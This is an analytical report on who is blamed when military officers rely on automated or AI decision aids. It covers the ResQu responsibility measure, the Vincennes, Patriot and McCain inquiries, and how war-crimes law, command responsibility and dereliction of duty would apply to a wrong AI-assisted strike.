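The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. It applies only when the person lacks control, so it doesn't cover an analyst who has the time, sources and authority to check information but doesn't do so.

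Devitt distinguishes "bad apples", soldiers who kill civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who can no longer make sound decisions, from good apples whom the armed force has "cooked" by placing them in conditions where they cannot decide well. AI can create such conditions by surrounding operators with assessments that push them to comply. Devitt expects society to punish the operators after an incident, while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

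On Devitt's account, a person deserves moral blame only if they contributed significantly to the harm through a faulty action, understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Someone who acted on false information is not blameworthy unless they kept themselves from learning the truth. An analyst with 20 seconds and no access to the original photograph would not meet several of these conditions, but the general who imposed that pace might meet them all.

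Such an analyst can be blamed for a strike while AI shields commanders from blame for it, as some fear it will. Filler describes a situation in which operators have no practical means of intervening, while senior leaders claim that they lacked knowledge, control or evidence. This pushes accountability downward, so the analyst could lose their job while the general keeps theirs.

The operator is likely to become the crumple zone when investigators ask who clicked "approve" but not who decided how much time that person had. Detailed logs could make this worse, since software can time an analyst's clicks to the second but not record a general's spoken demand for more targets. Filler is more hopeful and argues that logs can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account. That would require logs of the commander's own decisions, including the order to use the system and the choice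 of confidence threshold for nominating a target.

A commander is shielded from blame only if superiors accept "I followed the system" as a complete answer. They are more likely to accept it if they ordered everyone to use the system, because rejecting the excuse would expose their own decision. But military tradition gives them a strong reason to reject it. Filler writes that under US Navy regulations, a captain can lose command if the ship negligently collides with another, even if the captain was asleep at the time. Superiors who applied this rule to targeting software would no longer excuse the commander, but they could still blame the analyst too.

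### The human share of a decision

The argument about crumple zones depends on how much the person contributed to the decision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate this contribution. It is the share of the uncertainty about a person's actions that remains once one knows what the machine recommended.

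The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. If an officer attacks everything, nobody has to guess what the officer will do, and the entropy is zero. If the officer attacks half of all objects and nobody can tell which half, the entropy is one bit, the same as for a coin toss. Call the officer's action X and the machine's output Y. The human share is then:

Share = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

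H(X) is the entropy of the officer's actions, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once the machine's output is known. H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the actions and the output. The original paper gives the second version of the formula correctly, but three later papers on the model print H(X) in place of H(Y).

In an invented case, software classifies 1,000 objects, calling 500 "target" and 500 "not a target". The officer attacks 475 of the supposed targets and 25 of the other objects, and spares the rest. The officer therefore attacks 500 objects and spares 500, so H(X) is one bit.

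Someone who knows the software's output can predict the officer's action correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05), or about 0.29 bits. Dividing by one bit gives a human share of 0.29. If the officer followed the software 99% of the time, the share would be 0.08.

| How often the officer follows the software | Departures in 1,000 decisions | Human share |
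|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows a weakness in the measure. It reflects how far a person's decisions depart from what the machine's output would predict, but not how much care the person took. An officer who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every object would have a share of 1, while one who studied each file for an hour and reached the same conclusion as an excellent system would have a share near zero.

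Another problem is that an approving officer usually sees only nominations. If the software's output is always "target", it doesn't help predict which files the officer will reject. An officer who rejects even one nomination in 100 then has a share of 1. To avoid this result, an investigator would have to include the objects that the software passed over, which the officer never saw.

Douer and Meyer designed the measure to predict average contributions when engineers compare possible systems, not to judge a single past decision. They used it to calculate the share an ideally rational person would have. In their example, that share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, and came close to zero when it was more than three times as good. They assumed that the person knew how accurate the machine was, and that the two used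 the same values for the possible outcomes but different evidence. An officer who relies on the same outdated database as the software would probably contribute even less.

### Calculated and felt responsibility

People do not use machines as an ideally rational person would. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave 60 students the rectangle task without observers. The researchers made the two groups of rectangles overlap more for half of the students, who could tell them apart only poorly, while the other half could do so well. Each student worked with a good system, which caught 87% of the defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound ones, and with a poor one, which caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%.

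In the table below, the calculated share is the share an ideally rational person would have had. The measured share comes from what the students did. The last column gives the students' average rating, from 1 to 7, of how much they had contributed.

| Student's ability | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
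| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row. Students with poor ability should have left nearly everything to the good system but intervened far more often than was useful. They would have scored better by copying its light every time. Douer and Meyer found much the same in another experiment with 30 students, whose measured share was 43%. This is under-reliance on the machine, the opposite of what people fear from officers in a hurry. However, the students received feedback after every item, and nobody was pressing them for more.

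The students' sense of how much they had contributed matched their actual contribution quite closely, which suggests that an officer who claims to have added little to a decision may be telling the truth.

The students' ratings also suggest that people can regard someone as responsible for a process to which that person adds little. On the original scales, students with poor ability rated their own contribution with the good system at 2.5 on average, but gave 4.3 to the statement that, when aided by the system, "a human remains responsible for the classification process". The questions differed too much for an exact comparison. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and stressed how similarly they rose and fell.

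### Whether a small share reduces a duty

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines this question at an Israeli cheese factory, among people with a stake in the answer. An alert there tells an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready to be flushed with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, while checking an empty one in person costs 750 shekels in lost production. Because false alerts are so rare, the cheapest policy is to obey every alert, even a doubtful one. An operator who follows this policy always does what the machine indicates, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is zero.

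Douer and colleagues described a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk, and asked five employees for their views. A control-room operator assigned little responsibility to the operator in the scenario. The shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker blamed the operator heavily or entirely, even though the operator had followed the alert. In another scenario, the operator checked an alert that turned out to be correct. Most of the five approved of the check, but three still held the operator responsible for the delay. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to support a general conclusion.

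The managers also had a point, because the calculation allowed the operator only two choices, flushing the tank or walking to it. The supervisor said that the operator could have called, and in the scenario the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier. On the paper's figures, an alert that an operator doubts has about a 0.22% chance of being false, so a call would have been worth making if it cost less than about 11 shekels (0.22% of 5,040). There was much more reason to doubt this alert than the average one, because a tank normally lasts four hours.

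The operator's calculated share of responsibility was zero, yet the operator could still have prevented the loss with little effort. Whether someone ought to make a check depends on how much time and effort it takes and what it might prevent, not on how often that person departs from the machine's advice. The colonel is weighing a ten-minute delay against the lives of the mechanics in the garage, so even a small chance of error can be enough to require another look.

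An officer's own neglect can also produce a low share. Suppose two officers each follow the software 99% of the time and have a share of 0.08. One has 20 seconds per file and cannot open the sources. The other has an hour and full access but goes to lunch instead of checking them. If a low share were an excuse, the second officer would be excused for neglecting the check. Filler likewise argues that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is no better than ordering fire on an unverified report, and that delegating a task does not delegate responsibility for it.

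Douer and Meyer distinguish *causal responsibility*, a person's actual influence on the outcome, from *role responsibility*, the duties that come with a post. They do not claim that their number determines who is guilty. They worry that organisations will give people duties they cannot fulfil and then punish them for failing.

Investigators can use the model to help detect this by comparing the share an officer could have contributed with the share the officer did contribute. If even a careful officer with the same time and information could have contributed only 8%, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. The officer has more to explain if a careful officer could have contributed 50% and this one contributed 8%.

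## Who was blamed after accidents with earlier automated systems

The experiments on blame mostly used invented accidents, but armed forces have also had to judge real ones. Investigators have completed inquiries into the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, the 2003 destruction of two allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries, and the 2017 collision between the USS John S. McCain and a tanker.

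The automated systems on these ships and in these batteries were not AI in today's sense, because engineers had written their rules by hand. But like today's decision-support systems, they supplied information to people who had very little time to check it.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with missiles about seven minutes after first detecting it, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers and displays so a crew can track many objects at once.

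Scholars draw opposite lessons from this shootdown. Crootof calls it automation bias, saying that Aegis marked the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and published by the US Department of Defense as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), does not fully support either account.

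Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The radar operators could not judge an object's size, so the crew did not have the clue Crootof mentions, that a fighter is half as big as a passenger plane.

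The F-14 label came from a person who misread an instrument. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The identification supervisor queried the Airbus with an instrument that did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, and he left it set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds. The instrument briefly showed a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the Airbus's symbol on the ship's large display screens.

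The main Aegis computers recorded only a civilian code from the Airbus. Military aircraft can send civilian codes too, so the code was evidence that the plane was an airliner but did not prove it.

The computers also showed the plane climbing steadily. But when it was about 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who coordinated tactical information began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting. Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not display altitude.

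Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor's mind had distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

Crootof is therefore right that the crew accepted a wrong label, and Kahn and colleagues are right that correct data did not change their minds. But the adviser never looked at the computer's altitude reading. The main failure was misplaced trust between people, each of whom took a colleague's statement as fact. An approving officer who reads a colleague's summary of an AI system's output is in a similar position.

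A few people had doubts. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. Operators on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the plane was a pilgrim flight. They said they reported this to an officer, but he did not recall hearing it.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computers' data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought this one fact was unlikely to have settled the matter, because Rogers had less than five minutes and the plane was not answering warnings.

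The military recognised the same day that it had destroyed an airliner, when Flight 655 failed to arrive in Dubai. But more than nine hours after the shot, the crew of the Vincennes still reported that an F-14 had been descending through 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of that altitude to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell.

Crowe had at first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's data tapes showed that both claims were wrong, but engineers could not recover from them what Rogers and his two main advisers had done at their consoles.

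### The letter of censure

Before the Pentagon released the findings, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported from leaks that the blame had fallen on the operators, not on Aegis. This was partly correct. Fogarty found that the system had worked as designed and that people had passed on false information, but he found no negligence and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone.

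Crist went slightly further and sent the air-threat adviser a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. Crowe asked for the letter to be withdrawn, arguing that the officer was not culpable and that a letter meant as private guidance could not stay private amid so much publicity. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed and had it withdrawn. President Reagan agreed with the findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

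Crowe's defence of Rogers closely resembles the excuse that people now expect from officers who use AI. Crowe wrote that a captain in combat cannot double-check every report and has to rely on subordinates. He assigned the main responsibility to Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it, and did not blame the software or a junior sailor.

Neither man treated the equipment's poor design as anyone's fault, but both wanted it changed. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the transponder instrument follow its target. Crowe wanted engineers to redesign the displays so that a captain could pick out vital data quickly.

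### Patriot missiles, 2003

Early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing its pilot and navigator. Here the system did misidentify the aircraft. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the crew. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, queried its transponder, got no answer and fired.

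The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including a missing transponder reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

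Several other problems kept the mistake from being caught. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air traffic.

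The board found that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This is the clearest error of commission in the three cases, but it is less clear whether it was automation bias. The crew had completed its training, and its one independent check, the transponder query, seemed to confirm the symbol. The excessive trust in the system came more from the training and the rules than from the crew's judgement that night.

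The board listed several contributory factors instead of naming a single culprit. They included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the missing codes, the Tornado's transponder and the planning of air routes. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules. The published summary mentions no punishment, but it covers only the British inquiry. The US Army conducted its own investigations, so the summary does not show whether any American soldier was disciplined.

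On 2 April 2003, less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reached conclusions similar to the British ones. It criticised the transponder checks, the lack of a shared picture of the airspace and the largely automatic operation of the system by soldiers whom the Army had trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

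### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The crew of the destroyer John S. McCain steered by touch screen. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had come to distrust the system, which issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, most of them about steering and quickly fixed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporters at ProPublica, write that he often ran it in a backup mode that switched off some of the automation. Normal mode required two sailors to confirm any transfer of steering between consoles, but in backup mode one console could take control by itself. Neither Sanchez nor the Navy clearly understood this danger.

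Before dawn on 21 August, in heavy traffic near Singapore, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He told a second sailor, at the next console, to take over the speed. During the change, somebody also transferred the steering. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, turned the wheel, felt no response and called out that he had lost steering.

The ship could still steer, but only from the other console. Each screen showed which station had control, in a small box of green text that neither man noticed. The transfer had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When the second sailor tried to slow the ship, only the left propeller slowed, and the ship swung left. Officers concentrated on the steering, which had given them many false alarms. The McCain hit a tanker 3 minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call, and ten sailors died.

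The collision was obvious, but the crew could not explain it. Bordeaux and two others at the consoles denied touching anything that could have moved the steering. Investigators relied on the system's digital logs, which showed no malfunction, and concluded that a sailor must have moved it.

Sanchez's distrust resembles algorithm aversion, but he had some grounds for it. The automation he avoided was unreliable, and he had no adequate manual explaining what protection he would lose without it.

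### Punishment and the steering screens

The Navy punished people at several levels. Sanchez lost his command and was initially charged with negligent homicide. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, received a letter of reprimand, forfeited $6,000 in pay and had to request retirement, as CBS News' *Former USS John McCain officer pleads guilty after deadly collision* and ProPublica reported. According to Navy Times' *Former McCain CO sentenced at court martial for fatal collision* (2018), he had failed to set a proper watch and take control during a system failure, among other duties.

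His second-in-command was dismissed from that post and received a punitive letter. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports that Chief Jeffery Butler admitted he had inadequately trained the bridge sailors. Butler himself had received at most an hour of training on the system. The judge refused his request to keep his rank, which was worth about $200,000 in retirement pay. Bordeaux, who had steered the ship alone only six times before, lost pay and rank. The Navy also fired or forced out five commanders senior to Sanchez, including four admirals.

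The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a civilian agency, looked for causes, not offences. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributed the collision mainly to the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The agency's detailed findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision*, add that the design of the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control, and the sailors were acutely tired.

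The NTSB found that the crew would probably have avoided the tanker if they had pressed the emergency override button on the main console. Its formal statement of probable cause mentioned the backup mode but not the screen design. Crootof's summary, that a confusing interface led to the accident, therefore gives the design more weight than the NTSB did.

The Navy was less consistent. In its review, it acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the system transferred control, and investigators found that nobody had clearly explained them to crews. A Navy spokesman still said the system had not played a major role, and blamed human error made worse by complacency and overconfidence. Yet the Navy decided to have the original developer, Northrop Grumman, install physical throttles and simpler screens. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or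 deploying the system.

The punishments and the NTSB's findings can both be justified. Sanchez had rejected advice to put extra sailors on watch because he wanted the crew to have another hour of rest, and a captain can neglect a duty even on a badly designed ship. The case against Butler and Bordeaux is weaker, because the Navy punished them for lacking knowledge it had not given them.

### Where the blame went

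| | Vincennes | Patriot (Tornado) | McCain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 3 min 40 s for the captain | About 1 min | 3 min 19 s |
| What misled the crew | A misread code and false spoken reports | A wrong symbol and a silent transponder | An unnoticed transfer of steering |
| Official view of the crew | No negligence | Followed the rules | Neglected duties |
| Known penalties | None; censure withdrawn | None in the British summary | Captain, second-in-command, chief and helmsman; five senior commanders removed |

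The Navy punished nobody after the Vincennes killed 290 people but punished many people after ten died on the McCain, so the number of deaths does not explain the penalties. One possible reason is that the Vincennes was in combat and the McCain was on a routine voyage. Another is that the Vincennes killed foreign civilians, while the McCain's dead were American sailors whose families sat in the courtroom. Rogers had also acted within his rules of engagement, while Sanchez had broken standing orders. Because all these differences occurred together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

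Officials did not protect the crew by blaming the machine in any of the three cases. The Pentagon defended Aegis and the Navy defended its steering system, perhaps because both meant to keep using them. This is evidence against the idea that officers will simply blame the software, at least where their superiors have an interest in its reputation. The British board was more willing to criticise Patriot, which belonged to another country's army.

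Relying on bad information did protect Rogers, because Crowe accepted that he had to believe what his team told him. Sanchez could not use that defence as easily, because the problem was how he had prepared and staffed the bridge, which was his own job. An officer who approves a wrong strike might therefore be excused for believing a false file, but not for running a cell in which nobody had time to check it.

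Bordeaux comes closest to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but he did not take the blame alone, since his captain and four admirals also lost their posts. As far as the public record shows, the designers escaped blame in every case, even though investigators found something to improve in all three systems.

Three cases are too few to show how often any of this happens. If the Patriot crew went unpunished, one of the three accidents led to penalties. Even with a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of penalties would run from about 1% to 91%. This sample is not random, because the accidents are famous, their inquiries were unusually thorough, and American crews were operating the equipment in all three.

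These accidents also provide almost no evidence about mistakes that nobody recognises. Somebody was certain to investigate each one, because an airliner was overdue, a friendly aircraft did not return or a destroyer had a hole in its side.

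## What law and military discipline require

After the McCain collision, Commander Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, an offence that does not require intent to harm anyone. Most war crimes require a far more culpable state of mind. An officer who approves a strike because of a wrong AI summary could therefore be innocent of a war crime but guilty of neglecting a duty, or innocent of both and still lose a command. The outcome depends largely on what the officer intended, knew or should have considered.

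Any account of how courts would apply these rules to AI is partly a prediction. Nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system when the legal scholar Marta Bo wrote *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* in 2025.

### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but the Pentagon's Law of War Manual contains a similar duty. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on recent changes to the Manual, explains that a precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, including the time available, the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and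 the military value of the attack. A colonel considering a strike on a fuel depot can usually wait ten minutes for a new picture, but may not be able to if friendly troops are under fire.

The Manual allows officers to rely on information they have not observed themselves, and it sets no fixed standard of proof. Officers must honestly believe that the target is military, and may not act on speculation. A second commentary from the Lieber Institute quotes the rule that officers may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions.

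Since 2023, the Manual has also required commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The 2015 edition stated that no such legal presumption existed. The change would do little to protect the bus garage, because the false summary is itself information indicating that the garage is a military target.

An officer can meet these requirements without understanding how a language model produces text, just as a pilot may rely on radar without being able to explain its circuits. An officer who cannot inspect a model's reasoning can still check its sources and compare its output with other evidence. In the garage case, the colonel could ask which record supports the word "depot", how old it is and whether anyone has looked at the site since. If nobody can answer, the colonel can order a new picture, wait or refuse.

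Filler sets a stricter standard than the Manual, which lets officers rely on available information from many sources. Under Filler's standard, commanders must be able to foresee the effects of what they use, so they may not lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. Filler would sometimes prefer a simpler, more predictable system to a more advanced one. In practice the two standards may lead to the same precaution, because an officer who can't tell when a system is likely to be wrong needs an independent check.

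The Manual describes measures against cognitive bias, such as training and "red-teaming" (asking people to argue against a plan), as going beyond what the law requires. The first Lieber commentary disagrees, arguing that if a force knows that bias causes misidentification and that these measures reduce it, the measures are feasible precautions and therefore compulsory. By that reasoning, an army that knows about automation bias may have a legal duty to train its staff against it.

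A weakness of the feasibility test is that commanders who speed up the work also leave less time for checks. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that AI-driven speed could become the standard by which lawyers judge what is reasonable. However, the Manual's duties apply to everyone who plans, authorises or makes other decisions about an attack. An investigator can therefore ask whether the pace was reasonable, as well as whether the colonel did enough in the time allowed.

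### War crimes

Scharf and Bazzy write in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026) that a war-crime conviction usually requires that the accused acted purposely or knowingly. A colonel who honestly believes that the garage is a fuel depot does not intend to attack civilians. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller gives a similar example without AI, in which a soldier attacks a vehicle, genuinely believing it is an enemy tank. If a crime requires intent, the belief need not be reasonable, although a court may doubt that an absurd belief was honest.

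Scholars disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so an officer who never noticed a warning was careless rather than reckless. Crootof (2016) writes in *War torts* that war crimes must be "willful", and that for some violations this includes recklessness. Bo writes that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent, but expects courts to put more weight on knowledge and risk as AI spreads. The disagreement matters most for an officer who sees a warning, understands it and approves the strike anyway.

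It is a separate war crime to attack a real military target while knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. Scharf and Bazzy discuss an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool used his intercepted calls to estimate where he was. Officers approved the strike despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

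The legality of the strike depends on how many deaths the officers expected and how much military value they placed on killing Biari. Relying on the AI's estimate of his location would not excuse a bad judgement about either. The estimate was good enough to find him, and the officers had been warned about the buildings. Scharf and Bazzy nevertheless present the strike as an example of how AI complicates accountability.

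### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to meet than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If a general demands more approvals than anyone can check and a colonel makes an honest mistake as a result, the colonel has committed no crime, so the general is not liable under this doctrine, however unreasonable the pace.

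Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to ensure that developers had designed and tested the system properly, and would have to monitor it and step in when it went wrong. The duty to punish would apply to the people behind the system. Since commanders must already look for reasonably available information, they could not accept the software's recommendations blindly.

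The proposal would make it easier to convict a general who knew that the database was unreliable. But software has no mental state, so it cannot commit the crime that the doctrine requires. A court would have to drop that requirement or pretend that the software had met it, and judges have good reason not to expand the definition of a crime after the act. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers and procurement officials as commanders. Traditionally, a commander must have effective control over subordinates, including the ability to prevent or punish their crimes, and an engineer who writes a ranking function has no such power over a colonel.

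The other proposal would hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This fits the general's case better, but almost any decision to work faster makes some wrongful strike more likely, so courts would have to decide how much added risk is criminal.

### Dereliction of duty

US military law has an offence that fits careless reliance more closely. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, prosecutors must prove that a person had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it willfully, negligently or through inexcusable inefficiency. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same or similar circumstances. In *United States v. Blanks*, the Court of Appeals for the Armed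 Forces confirmed that negligence is enough for a conviction.

Honest reliance on AI is a defence only if a prudent officer would also have relied on it. The written procedure matters because a duty can come from a regulation, an order, a standard procedure or military custom. If the procedure requires the approving officer to check when somebody last identified the target, a prosecutor can point to the officer's failure to check. If it requires only an analyst's signature, the prosecutor has to argue from the broader duty to verify.

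Charges can specify exactly what an officer failed to do. *United States v. Lawson*, decided by the Court of Military Appeals in 1993, concerned an officer who had posted Marines as road guides for a night movement in the desert. The recovery operation missed one of them, Lance Corporal Rother, who died of exposure. The charges included failing to post Rother with a partner, failing to post him along the main route and failing to obtain a list of the people to be posted. A charge over the garage strike could similarly cite the colonel's failure to open a particular photograph.

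Article 92 does not apply to failures caused by ineptitude. Its example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. An officer who was never taught to interpret a confidence score might use the same defence, though the Navy punished sailors on the McCain who had received very little training.

The maximum penalties depend heavily on the result:

| Type of dereliction | No death or serious injury | Death or serious injury |
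|---|---|---|
| Negligent or inexcusably inefficient | 3 months' confinement and loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months | 18 months' confinement, loss of all pay and a bad-conduct discharge |
| Willful | 6 months' confinement, loss of all pay and a bad-conduct discharge | 2 years' confinement, loss of all pay and a dishonorable discharge |

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the officer intended to cause a death. The rule covers the death of anyone other than the accused, including foreign civilians.

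### Administrative penalties and the Kunduz hospital

Superiors can also reprimand officers, send them for retraining or remove them from command, all without a criminal trial. Officers who honestly relied on AI-supplied information have the least protection here, because a superior only has to conclude that their judgement or performance fell short.

The US military chose this route after the strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. The crew of an AC-130U gunship supporting US and Afghan ground forces meant to fire on a building held by insurgents about 400 metres from the hospital. DW's *US military* (2016) reported that 42 people died and about 37 were wounded.

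Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation. According to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2016), their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence. They attributed the strike to human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue and a high pace of operations contributed. They concluded that neither the aircrew nor the ground force knew that the target was a hospital. The Greenfield Recorder (2016) quoted the investigators as calling the attack a "disproportional response to a threat that didn't exist".

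The US commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the inquiry did not classify the strike as a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Campbell dealt with 12 of them and referred five to superiors in the United States, including one he had already removed from command. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. According to DW, nobody faced criminal charges.

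These penalties were serious, since a reprimand can end an officer's career. The lack of intent explains why there was no war-crime case, but it did not rule out a charge of negligent dereliction, which requires no intent. The public summary does not explain why commanders stopped at administrative penalties. Courthouse News reported that MSF's president, Meinie Nicolai, called it "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack.

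Kunduz also shows that an inquiry can lead to improvements without a criminal trial. The command trained more than 9,000 personnel on the rules for using force and began loading the no-strike list into aircraft systems in advance, so crews depended less on messages received after take-off. AI did not cause the error, but a crew using AI could also confuse two buildings 400 metres apart.

### The responsibility of the state

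A state is responsible if its forces breach its international obligations, generally without proof that any one person had a guilty mind. This matters when different people hold different pieces of the relevant information. Suppose the database office knew that the garage entry was overdue for review, but the colonel did not. No individual had both that knowledge and the authority to approve the strike, but the state could have checked the entry and didn't.

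Woodcock and Dorsey make a similar argument about military databases. They say identifying targets with information known to be out of date is arguably reckless disregard for civilians, not a genuine accident. Proving recklessness would require evidence of what each office knew, and armed forces usually keep such records secret.

If the state's forces took every feasible precaution and still hit the garage, the state may not have committed a breach. Crootof points out that it would then owe no reparations. Even when a state is responsible, reparations may not reach the people harmed.

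### One strike judged three ways

Suppose a US colonel reads an AI summary that calls a garage an active fuel depot, then approves a missile strike that kills mechanics there. The colonel's legal position depends on the circumstances.

The summary and the screen give no date for the identification, so the colonel has no warning sign. The colonel reads the whole file and follows the procedure, which makes another office responsible for keeping records current.

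The screen shows that the last identification was eight years ago, and an analyst has typed "possible buses". The colonel ignores these warnings and approves the strike without taking ten minutes to get a new picture.

A general who knows that many records are out of date orders the colonel to decide on 180 files an hour, an impossible pace that leaves 20 seconds for each.

| Route | No warning sign | Warning ignored | Impossible pace |
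|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | No | Only if recklessness is enough and the colonel understood the risk | Unlikely for the colonel; uncertain for the general |
| Command responsibility | No | Only if the colonel committed a crime that a superior should have prevented or punished | No, unless the colonel committed a crime |
| Dereliction of duty | Unlikely | Strong case against the colonel | Possible for both, with a stronger case against the general |
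| Administrative penalty | Possible | Very likely | Possible for both |
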